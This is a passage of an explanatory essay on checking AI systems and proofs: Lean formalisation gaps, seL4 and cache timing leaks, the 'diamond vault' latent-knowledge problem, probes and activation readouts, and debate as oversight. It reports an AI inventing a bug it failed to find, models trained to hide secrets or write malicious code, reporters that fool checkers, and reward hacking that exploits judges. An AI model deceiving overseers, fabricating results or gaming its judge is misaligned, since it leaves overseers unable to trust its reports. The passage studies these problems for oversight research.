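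Even when the formal statement is faithful, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, with a proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². That factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the written argument was sound.

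They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. The model took about 88 hours to find the proof, and formalising and verifying it in Lean took another 17. The result would settle one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, has called the problem "apparently" solved and says the proof still needs examination.

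Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in Lean needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, both the bound and the method of proof differ. The comparison does not show that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

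Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof once experts have read the formal statement. But the kernel has not checked the paper's lemmas as written, so they need the same review as any other paper's before mathematicians use them in their own work.

### An operating system with a proof

Proof assistants can also check claims about software, which brings them closer to the physical world. The seL4 kernel, which withstood attacks in the HACMS programme, is the core of an operating system. It controls a computer's memory and decides which programs may communicate. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and his colleagues in Australia finished proving it correct in a proof assistant called Isabelle/HOL. They wrote a specification of how the kernel should respond to every request, then proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code never do anything the specification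 rules out. This means, for example, that no request can make the code write past the end of a block of memory, a common source of security flaws.

The proof took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, including work on tools. Later proofs showed that the specification itself prevents programs from changing or reading one another's data without permission. Another team linked the C code to the machine code for some ARM processors, so users of that version no longer have to trust the compiler.

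The original proof also rested on assumptions about the rest of the machine, which Klein and his colleagues stated openly:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The processor and memory work as described | On some memory chips, repeated access to one row can change bits in the next |
| About 600 lines of assembly code are correct | The proof does not cover a mistake there |
| The start-up code leaves the machine in the right state | The kernel would begin in a state that the proof does not cover |
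| Devices do not write directly to protected memory | A faulty network card could overwrite the kernel |

Isabelle can't test any of these, because they are claims about hardware or about code outside the proof. Engineers have to test them or write separate proofs of them, which rely on further assumptions.

The proof about reading other programs' data has another limit, which is that its model includes the data programs can read from memory but not how long each read takes. On a real processor, programs share a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. A spy program can fill the cache with its own data, wait while a second program runs, and then read its data again and time the reads. If the second program uses a lot of memory, it pushes the spy's data out of the cache, which makes these reads slower. The spy can therefore use the read times to tell whether the second program used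 a lot of memory.

If the amount of memory used depends on a secret, the spy learns something about that secret. If this reveals one bit 1,000 times a second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about a quarter of a second. The spy never reads anything it lacks permission to read, so the leak doesn't count as a violation in the model.

The seL4 team knew about timing attacks and explicitly excluded them from the proof. Adding a clock to the model would not be enough, because someone would also have to find out how long every operation takes on a real chip, and manufacturers seldom publish all the details. Researchers have instead measured timing leaks on particular processors and tested ways to clear shared caches between programs. Rechecking the original proof in Isabelle would not have revealed that the model needed a clock, because the proof itself contains no mistake.

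## The diamond vault: a system that knows more than its checkers

Researchers could confirm the timing leak by measuring it on real chips. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a harder case, in which people can't observe the fact they care about, although the AI system they depend on may represent it internally.

In the thought experiment, an AI runs a vault that guards a diamond. The vault has so many sensors and moving parts that its owners can understand only the simplest plans for using them, so they judge a plan by what the camera would show. A network called the predictor uses recent footage and a proposed series of actions to predict the next part of the video. People rate some of these predicted videos, a second network learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the plan whose video gets the best rating.

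Suppose one plan would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. The AI might choose this plan because the predicted video looks perfect. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor presumably has to represent what happened to the camera. This inference calls for caution, because the orbit networks predicted well without the model that researchers expected. But Christiano and colleagues are concerned only with cases where the predictor does represent the tampering and the owners don't find out.

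More cameras would help for a while, but a more capable AI might find plans that fool all of them, and the owners would have to keep adding cameras to keep up with their own security system. Christiano and colleagues would rather get the information from the predictor itself.

### Two reporters with the same score

The owners could train another network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They would train it on cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers correctly where people are unsure. But at least two very different reporters would do well in training.

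The direct translator reports what the predictor represents. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and reports what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
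|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | An empty pedestal | no | no | no |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | The diamond, with tape round the edge | no | no | no |
| A thief alters the camera's software without trace and takes the diamond | The diamond | none | no | yes |

The first three cases can go into the training data, and both reporters get them right. The reporters differ only in the fourth, which has no label because nobody watching could tell what happened.

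Mistakes in the labels would make things worse, because training would then favour the human simulator. If people label 10,000 videos and thieves have fooled them in 50, the direct translator's answers will disagree with 50 labels and the simulator's with none.

### Three remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test each remedy by looking for a plausible situation in which it would still produce a bad reporter. They reject the remedy if they find even one, however unlikely, because they want a method that works no matter how capable the AI becomes. Their counterexamples therefore show what training could produce, which may not be what training usually produces.

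One way to get better-informed labels is for the person who operates the vault to try to deceive other people and then label the video truthfully. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the label wrong, but one that checks all 100 weaknesses gets it right, while still reasoning only with what people know. This second reporter would miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no person has discovered.

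AI assistants could teach the labellers such facts, but training may discover things with much less effort than science can. Training adjusts a network in small steps over a huge amount of data and keeps whatever improves the predictions, whether or not anyone could explain why. A network that predicts how proteins fold may take far less computation to train than one that can also explain the folding. Christiano argues that the search that finds a model may be far larger than anything the finished AI can do while answering a question. If so, nobody could split that search into pieces for assistants to redo or for AI systems to debate in front of a judge.

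People might skip the search and adopt the AI's finished model, but that model might describe the world in terms of atoms, or something stranger, and contain no concept of a diamond. They could then predict the next video perfectly and still not know whether the diamond had been stolen. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching the AI's concepts to human ones "ontology identification", and most of their report is about it.

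**Penalties on complex reporters.** The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people interpret what they see, while the direct translator needs only a way to find the diamond in the predictor's model. Training that penalises complex networks might therefore produce the translator. The translator loses this advantage if the predictor's model is large enough. Suppose it takes 10 million numbers to describe how people interpret videos, and the translator needs one number for each part of the predictor's model that is relevant to the diamond. The translator is simpler than the simulator if there are a million such parts, but more complex if there are a billion.

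One could also penalise slow reporters. This would favour the translator, which can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to reason from the video afresh. A large enough predictor again weakens the advantage, since looking things up in it takes time too. Christiano and colleagues are less sure of this counterexample, because there may be training cases in which imitating a person is so slow that translation is always quicker.

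**Consistency checks.** Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond. In one video the screen later tears, and in an otherwise identical video it holds. A human simulator would report a theft only in the first case, although the thief did the same thing in both. Someone who compared the two answers would become suspicious, so training could penalise inconsistent pairs of answers like these.

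A bad reporter could avoid the penalty by telling consistent stories. It might say that in the second case the thief put up the screen and then fled without the diamond. Finding such stories could be hard, but the difficulty depends on how thoroughly people check, not on the size of the predictor. So for a large enough predictor, deceiving the checkers could again be easier than translating. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight". Christiano put the chance that a solution for the worst case exists at perhaps 50 per cent.

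### Looking for truth without labels

None of this shows which reporter a real network would learn. The research group EleutherAI notes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the most common way to find out what information a network holds is some version of asking it. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues instead used a consistency check to train a probe to find true statements, without labeling which statements were true.

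They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". The probe read the language model's activations for each and produced two probabilities of truth, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimised

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second stops the probe from assigning a probability of one half to everything, which would add 0.25 to the loss. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when the prompt led a model to answer wrongly.

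But other things besides truth are consistent in this way. Suppose each question mentions the opinion of someone called Alice, who thinks Berlin is in Spain. For "Is Berlin in Spain?", a probe for truth gives p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1, and a probe for Alice's opinion gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0. Both have zero loss. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that a probe for any yes-or-no feature of the questions can have zero loss. In their experiments, some probes learned a character's opinion instead of the truth, and others learned which of two irrelevant words the researchers had added to the text. The consistency check therefore can't rule out a probe for Alice's opinion, which is a simple human simulator.

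### Models trained to keep a secret

A more recent approach is to train a model to hold a particular secret and then see whether others can extract it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. They confirmed that the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks that required the information. A second, smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess each secret:

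| Secret | Size of the model | Size of the auditor | Guesses | Best method on direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold", for which the model gives hints | 9 billion parameters | 4 billion | 1 | much less effective |
| A coded instruction that the model obeys | 70 billion | 8 billion | 5 | over 90% |
| Whether the user is male or female | 9 billion | 4 billion | 1 | over 90% |

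When pressed with direct questions to reveal its secret, the model mostly either did so or refused. The best methods needed no access to activations. They got the model to continue a text instead of answering a question, which avoided much of its training in secrecy. For the coded instruction, an AI judge compared the auditor's guesses with the real instruction and kept the best score. An auditor guessing the user's gender at random would be right half the time.

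Methods that read the model's activations also helped the auditor, but less. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not show up in the activations. The same kind of readings from a model without the secret generally didn't help the auditor, so the useful readings reflected the secret.

In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues reported much better results for reading the secret word from activations. They had trained those models almost entirely on conversations involving the secret, which left traces of it throughout the activations. When they later mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, the advantage shrank. Secrets that a model picks up during ordinary training may be even harder to find.

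The results show that a weaker system can sometimes extract information from a stronger one that denies having it. But the auditor knew there was a secret and what kind it was. Each secret was also easy to state in human terms, so the experiments didn't test the case where the AI's concepts differ from ours.

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), an earlier study of models with a secret word, counted a method as successful if at least one of ten guesses was right, because people can often check a short list by hand. That is reasonable for something like a password, which people can try out, but the vault's owners would learn nothing from a list that contained both "stolen" and "safe".

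### Models that describe networks

A language model can also describe what parts of a network respond to. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), OpenAI gave GPT-4 text excerpts and the activity of one neuron in GPT-2, a much weaker model, and asked for a short description of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and OpenAI scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activity. OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons in its largest version of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, and most scored poorly.

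The score doesn't depend on human opinion about what a neuron means, since anyone can measure the neuron's real activity. But it doesn't show whether the information in the neuron is true. In the vault, by contrast, the system that needs describing is the most capable one available.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their own internal features and how these features affected their answers. Existing analysis methods supplied the correct descriptions for training. A model generally explained its own computations better than a different model did, even a considerably more capable one. This is encouraging when no stronger model is available, but the training descriptions can't be better than the methods that produced them.

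Cywiński and colleagues found that their auditor did better with a list of words linked to the activations than with descriptions of internal features, so written descriptions aren't always the most useful output.

### Reading words a model could say

The most detailed attempt so far to read unspoken information from large models also produces lists of words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that dispose a model to say a particular word, either immediately or later on. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from the effect of a small change in the activations h at layer ℓ and position t on the final layer at the same or a later position t′. They averaged this effect over positions and a thousand texts:

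J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)].

Multiplying a layer's activations by J(ℓ) estimates what they would contribute to the final layer. The network's output step then turns the result into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and the highest-scoring words are the readout. Averaging over many texts picks out a general readiness to output a word rather than its use in one sentence.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the readout from the middle layers. To test whether the model used it, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the part of the activations that stands for "spider" with the part that stands for "ant". The answer changed to "6".

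They repeated this with 50 questions that required an unspoken middle step. Swapping that step produced the answer that fitted the new one in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap also took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, so the effect of "ant" did not simply come from a hidden "6".

The researchers also tested whether these word-like activations matter more than others. They found the direction for each middle step without using the lens, then split it into the part the lens can express and the rest. Swapping the first part changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, although that part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the swap from affecting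 the first part.

The models could also report some of this content. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, added the direction for a word such as "lightning", and asked what it noticed. The model named that word in most trials. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) likens such content to the small part of human brain activity that people can describe and reason with. The paper takes no position on whether the models have experiences.

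One test of Opus 4.5 resembles the vault. An auditing program gave the model invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model's reply did not mention the results, but the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading them. The model had therefore represented its source as deceptive without saying so. In another test, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one. "Fake" appeared in the readout before the model had written any word suggesting deception. The lens also gave clues about models that researchers had trained to misbehave. For one that tended to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

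### What a readout leaves open

The readout can include words for things the model does not treat as true. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange". If "stolen" appeared while the vault's predictor was running, the diamond might be gone, or the predictor might be representing a possible theft or predicting that the owners would worry about one.

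A word's absence from the lens readout proves even less. Gurnee and colleagues had a model continue a passage whose lines were roughly equal in length. The model broke its own lines in about the right place, so it was using the length, but numbers appeared in the readout only when the researchers asked a question that required it to count. In another test, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside a model as it read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers therefore warn that the lens might not show a well-practised kind of misbehaviour. The basic lens would also miss a fact that has no single word, because it reads only single items from the model's vocabulary.

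In all these studies, the experimenters already had the answers. Burns and colleagues used labelled questions to score their probe, Cywiński and colleagues had chosen the secrets, and Gurnee and colleagues knew that the animal was a spider and that the search results were false. Hiding the answers from an auditor puts the auditor in a position like that of the vault's owners, but the experimenters still need the answers to calculate a success rate.

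A high rate therefore shows that a method works on facts that people can check in other ways. The human simulator would pass the same kind of test. To learn how often a method is right about hidden thefts, the owners would need to open the vault in a random sample of the cases where the camera shows nothing wrong. This could work for diamonds, unless the thief has left a fake that also fools the inspectors. No such sample exists for a fact that nobody can check, even afterwards.

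## Debate: whether a weaker judge can check a stronger system

The owners of the diamond vault are in difficulty because their security system may know something they don't. People often generalise from cases like this and argue that only a system at least as capable as the one it checks can do the checking. The argument has three premises:

1. A checker must recognise every error that matters.
2. Some errors are recognisable only to someone who knows the fact at issue.
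3. The system that produces the answers knows facts that the checker does not.

The conclusion is that the checker must know at least as much as the producer, and so must be at least as capable. But the premises show at most that a checker needs certain facts. A guard who opens the vault and looks inside knows whether the diamond is there, even if he is no cleverer than the security system. Capability matters when hard reasoning is the only way to get the facts, as with a long calculation or a subtle flaw in a program.

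### Who checks the checker?

If the conclusion is right, the more capable checker still hasn't been checked. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, describes this problem as an infinite regress of verifiers. A verifier may be a person, a program or a whole community of mathematicians, and any of them can make a mistake. A second verifier therefore has to check the first, and a third has to check the second, until no verifiers are left. A program can't solve this by verifying itself, since a bug could make it wrongly report that it is correct. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can be certain that a proof, a program or an AI system is correct. Further checks can only raise the probability that it is, though he thinks they can give us "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for".

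*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that using more AGIs (AIs with abilities as general as a person's) as overseers only moves the uncertified part up a level. It also argues that if an overseer is weaker than the system it checks, the system could modify itself in at least one way that breaks the rules without being detected. The argument builds on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. But engineers can avoid this limit by running only programs that their checker can handle. And even if an undetectable modification exists, a particular system may never find it.

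The severity of the regress also depends on whether each checker has to be more capable than the last. If it does, the chain ends with the most powerful and least understood system. If checkers can instead get simpler, the chain may end with something people can read, such as the kernel that checks formal proofs. It therefore matters a great deal whether the premises are true.

### Finding an answer and checking one

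One way to find the prime factors of 8051 is to divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until the 23rd prime, 83, divides it evenly. Anyone given the answer, 83 × 97, can check it with one multiplication. The pair of factors is a certificate, meaning evidence for a claim that is much easier to check than to find. The gap widens quickly with larger numbers. John D. Cook notes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) that for the product of two 1,000-digit primes, checking the factors takes a split second and finding them is practically impossible.

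Where a certificate exists, the second premise fails. The checker doesn't have to know the factors beforehand, because the producer can supply them in a form the checker can verify without trusting the producer. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives everyday examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, including sudoku puzzles and a large website, which takes a team years to write but anyone can quickly try out. The website is a weaker example, since trying it out would not reveal a security flaw.

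Such examples have led to the slogan that verification is easier than generation. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that this intuition comes from problems in the class NP, defined roughly as those whose solutions are easy to verify. As a counterexample, he points out that it is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can determine for every program whether it stops.

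The commenters on his post mostly reply that the comparison is unfair, because the generator has to deal with one program and the verifier with all of them. A customer who asks for a program that stops, and receives one that might not, can send it back and ask for a clearer one. One commenter adds that whoever writes the program should also supply a proof that it stops, and that the customer can reject any proof that is too hard to follow.

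Another commenter suggests a number with exactly two prime factors as a better counterexample. Anyone can make one by multiplying 83 by 97, but a person who receives only the product, 8051, has to factor it to confirm that it qualifies. However, the maker already knows the factors, and including them would make the check easy.

These replies also weaken the first premise. A checker that accepts only what it can confirm doesn't have to recognise every error, though it will reject a lot of good work.

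Wentworth answers that this strategy is risky against an adversary, who will look for a program that only seems clear. He develops the point in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, using ordinary purchases as evidence. He believes that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find flaws that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix the flaws. Even a mathematical proof that a certain fridge was the best one for him would not help, because he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about his values.

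One commenter replies that a shopper only has to end up better off, which doesn't require finding every flaw. That seems right for fridges, and it also holds for fraud, where a reasonable chance of detection is often enough to make delegation worthwhile. But Wentworth says that his argument about AI requires only one property that is both necessary for human survival and hard to verify. An AI that lacked only that property would still be fatal, so a checker who failed to notice couldn't make up for it by catching other errors.

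A defender has to search a whole program to find a security flaw that an attacker has hidden in one place. But once someone says exactly where the flaw is, other people can usually confirm it, if necessary by using it to break in. A weak judge might therefore be able to check a stronger system if a second capable system searched for the flaws.

### A three-step dispute

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned this idea into a game. Two equally capable AI systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system said the most useful true things, and that system wins while the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and his colleagues say people will have to test this claim for each use.

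One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 8048 to 8055. The right answer is one (8053), but Alice says two, hoping to pass off 8051 as prime. The rules require her to split her total between the two halves of the range. Bob then says which half's count is wrong, and Alice has to split that count in the same way.

| Step | Alice's claims | The claim Bob disputes |
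|---|---|---|
| 1 | one prime in 8048–8051, one in 8052–8055 | 8048–8051 |
| 2 | none in 8048–8049, one in 8050–8051 | 8050–8051 |
| 3 | 8050 is not prime, 8051 is | 8051 is prime |

If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of her two halves must also be wrong, so Bob can always find a false number to challenge. The judge checks at each step that her two numbers add up to the disputed total, and at the end has to decide only whether 8051 is prime. Bob can settle that by showing that it equals 83 × 97. If Alice had answered truthfully, Bob would have had no false number to challenge, and the dispute would have ended with a number she was right about.

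The judge needs only one more addition each time the range doubles. After 100 steps, the debate could have settled a claim about 2¹⁰⁰ numbers (more than a million trillion trillion), although the judge would have tested only one of them and would not know which of the others are prime.

The general result comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require. Let H be the judge's verdict, 1 for Alice or 0 for Bob, on question q after the statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. Alice can win if

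∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob says, she has a reply, and so on until the judge finds in her favour. If only Alice speaks, debate can decide exactly the problems in NP, and her statement x₀ is a certificate. Each further statement extends the range. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows in the same way, however long it takes. They include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. The judge must reach a verdict in time that also grows only as a fixed power of the question's length.

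The theorem assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy for debates judged by people. In their example of choosing a holiday, Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge could have felt sure after any of these statements and been wrong, so a debate has to continue until one side has nothing more to say, even if the judge has already decided.

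In the only AI experiment in "AI Safety via Debate", two programs saw a handwritten digit and argued about which digit it was. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels, which the two programs took turns revealing. One program was honest and the other had to commit to a wrong digit. The judge chose correctly 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent when it had to name the digit from six random pixels. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because in the debate the judge was choosing between two digits instead of ten. When the dishonest program didn't have to commit to one digit and won if the judge named any wrong one, the judge was correct 74.4 per cent of the time.

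### How little the judge has to read

A judge's time is limited, so it matters how much of a debate he must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) a judge can read and still always reach the right verdict.

Take a calculation made up of s simple operations, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the result of every one. Bob either accepts them all or names one operation whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three more bits: the result and the two inputs. The total is at most

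log₂ s + 3.

For about a million operations (2²⁰), that is 23 bits. Squaring the number of operations, to about a trillion, adds only 20 more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that any problem that debate can efficiently decide can be decided with a number of bits that grows only as the logarithm of the question's length.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a checker must be able to repeat the producer's work. But the work still has to be done, and it takes two systems instead of one. Alice has to write out every result, and Bob has to find the mistake among them.

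### When nobody can find the error

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates in which people played both the debaters and the judge. They solved several problems by changing the rules, but found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They had no remedy for these "obfuscated arguments".

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps, all of which are necessary. One step is wrong, but neither debater can tell which. Bob has other reasons to think the conclusion false, but if he has to name the wrong step, he can only guess, with a 1 in 100 chance of being right. The judge can't side with Bob just because he insists there is a mistake somewhere, since he could say the same about a sound argument. In the dispute over primes, Bob could always tell which half was wrong, but when he can't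 locate the error, defending a false conclusion may be easier than refuting it.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution called prover–estimator debate. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, rather than having to name a false one. Alice may then challenge one probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim alone.

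In the example, Bob can give each step a probability of 0.99. On average, one step in 100 would then be false, so the estimates don't support Alice's conclusion. To win, she has to show that one of Bob's estimates is wrong, and she can't do that reliably if she doesn't know where the error is either. Bob can therefore win without finding the error.

An honest Alice may have trouble too. If all 100 steps are true and Bob again gives each 0.99, every estimate is nearly right and she has little to challenge. Yet if the steps are independent, his estimates imply only a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that all of them are true. The guarantee therefore assumes that a true claim has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change if the estimates are slightly off. An argument from three independent lines of evidence, each sufficient alone, would be stable, but a long chain of necessary steps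 would not. Nobody knows how many important truths have stable arguments. The guarantee also depends on the debaters having similar computing power and on the judge being right about the smallest claims.

### Trials with weaker judges

Experiments in 2024 gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate helped weaker AI judges answer questions about it. Training the debaters to be more persuasive improved the results. Kenton and colleagues mostly used tasks in which the judge saw everything, such as mathematics, code and logic. On those tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over "consultancy", in which one AI argues for one answer, and judges didn't consistently do better with debate than when they answered alone.

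*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with three other games between an overseer and a stronger system, including the party game Mafia and a search for hidden flaws in code. It measured strength by Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. For a given gap in ratings, chains of overseers succeeded most often in debate, but they succeeded less often in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger.

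Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suspect that some of the earlier gains came from showing the judge hidden evidence, not from helping him to verify an answer. In their own trial, the judge saw both the problem and the proposed answer. A stronger model, the proposer, solved programming problems or visual puzzles and defended its solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, and the researchers had a reliable way to score its verdict. The score was the average of the judge's F1 for correct and for incorrect solutions, in percentage points:

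| Task | Debater (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |

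The three large gains were statistically significant, although the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only about one puzzle in eight, yet a critic made it much better at judging solutions from a model that solved five in eight. This suggests that a checker doesn't have to be as capable as the system it checks. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions it would otherwise have approved.

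In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken, and treated the criticism as testimony. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at this task and the judge verifies what the critic says. This is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it. They also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, so their results support having a critic but do not show the gain from long disputes that the theory implies.

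The newest trial, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested people as well as AI judges. The researchers recruited 507 people for five experiments and asked them about little-known developments in science and technology, such as whether there are safety concerns about "mirror life". Each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

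| Who judged, and how | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, with weighted voting after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped the human judges, which eases an early worry of Irving and colleagues that judges might believe whatever they want to hear. But random guessing between two statements would be right half the time, so 57.6 per cent accuracy is a weak safeguard. When the second question was about a related matter that the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, which could easily be due to chance.

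The AI judges started at about 85 per cent accuracy, so they had much further to fall than people did. Claude Sonnet 4's decline just missed statistical significance, and most other AI judges had no gain comparable to people's. Discussion among several AI judges didn't reliably help either. When copies of the same judge disagreed, a correct minority gave up its answer more often than a mistaken minority adopted the correct one.

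Debate may be more useful in training, where a judge's verdicts shape what a model learns. A model trained this way can learn to please the judge without doing good work, which researchers call reward hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues gave the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. Kenton and colleagues' paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), also reports a test with a deliberately weakened judge. Under that judge, a model that could answer its critic became nearly as accurate as one trained under the normal judge without the extra turn. With the normal judge, the extra turn brought no advantage. The judge became less reliable as training went on in both set-ups, so debate slowed reward hacking but did not stop it. Carro and colleagues also mention a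 trial on mathematical reasoning in which training made the debaters more accurate but taught them to exploit the judge.

### Better checkers with the same blind spots

A more capable system that checks the work should at least make different mistakes from the system that produced it. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 1 per cent, but if they miss the same errors, they still miss 10 per cent.

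Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even after correcting for the agreement expected simply because good models are often right. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer substantially more often if they were generally accurate, and also if they came from one developer or shared a basic design. A weakness of this second measure is that some wrong answers are nearly right, so accurate models might prefer them for good reason.

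More recent work has found the same problem in models that act as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. That sounds low. But if n judges are equally accurate and every pair has correlation ρ, they provide only as much information as

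n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

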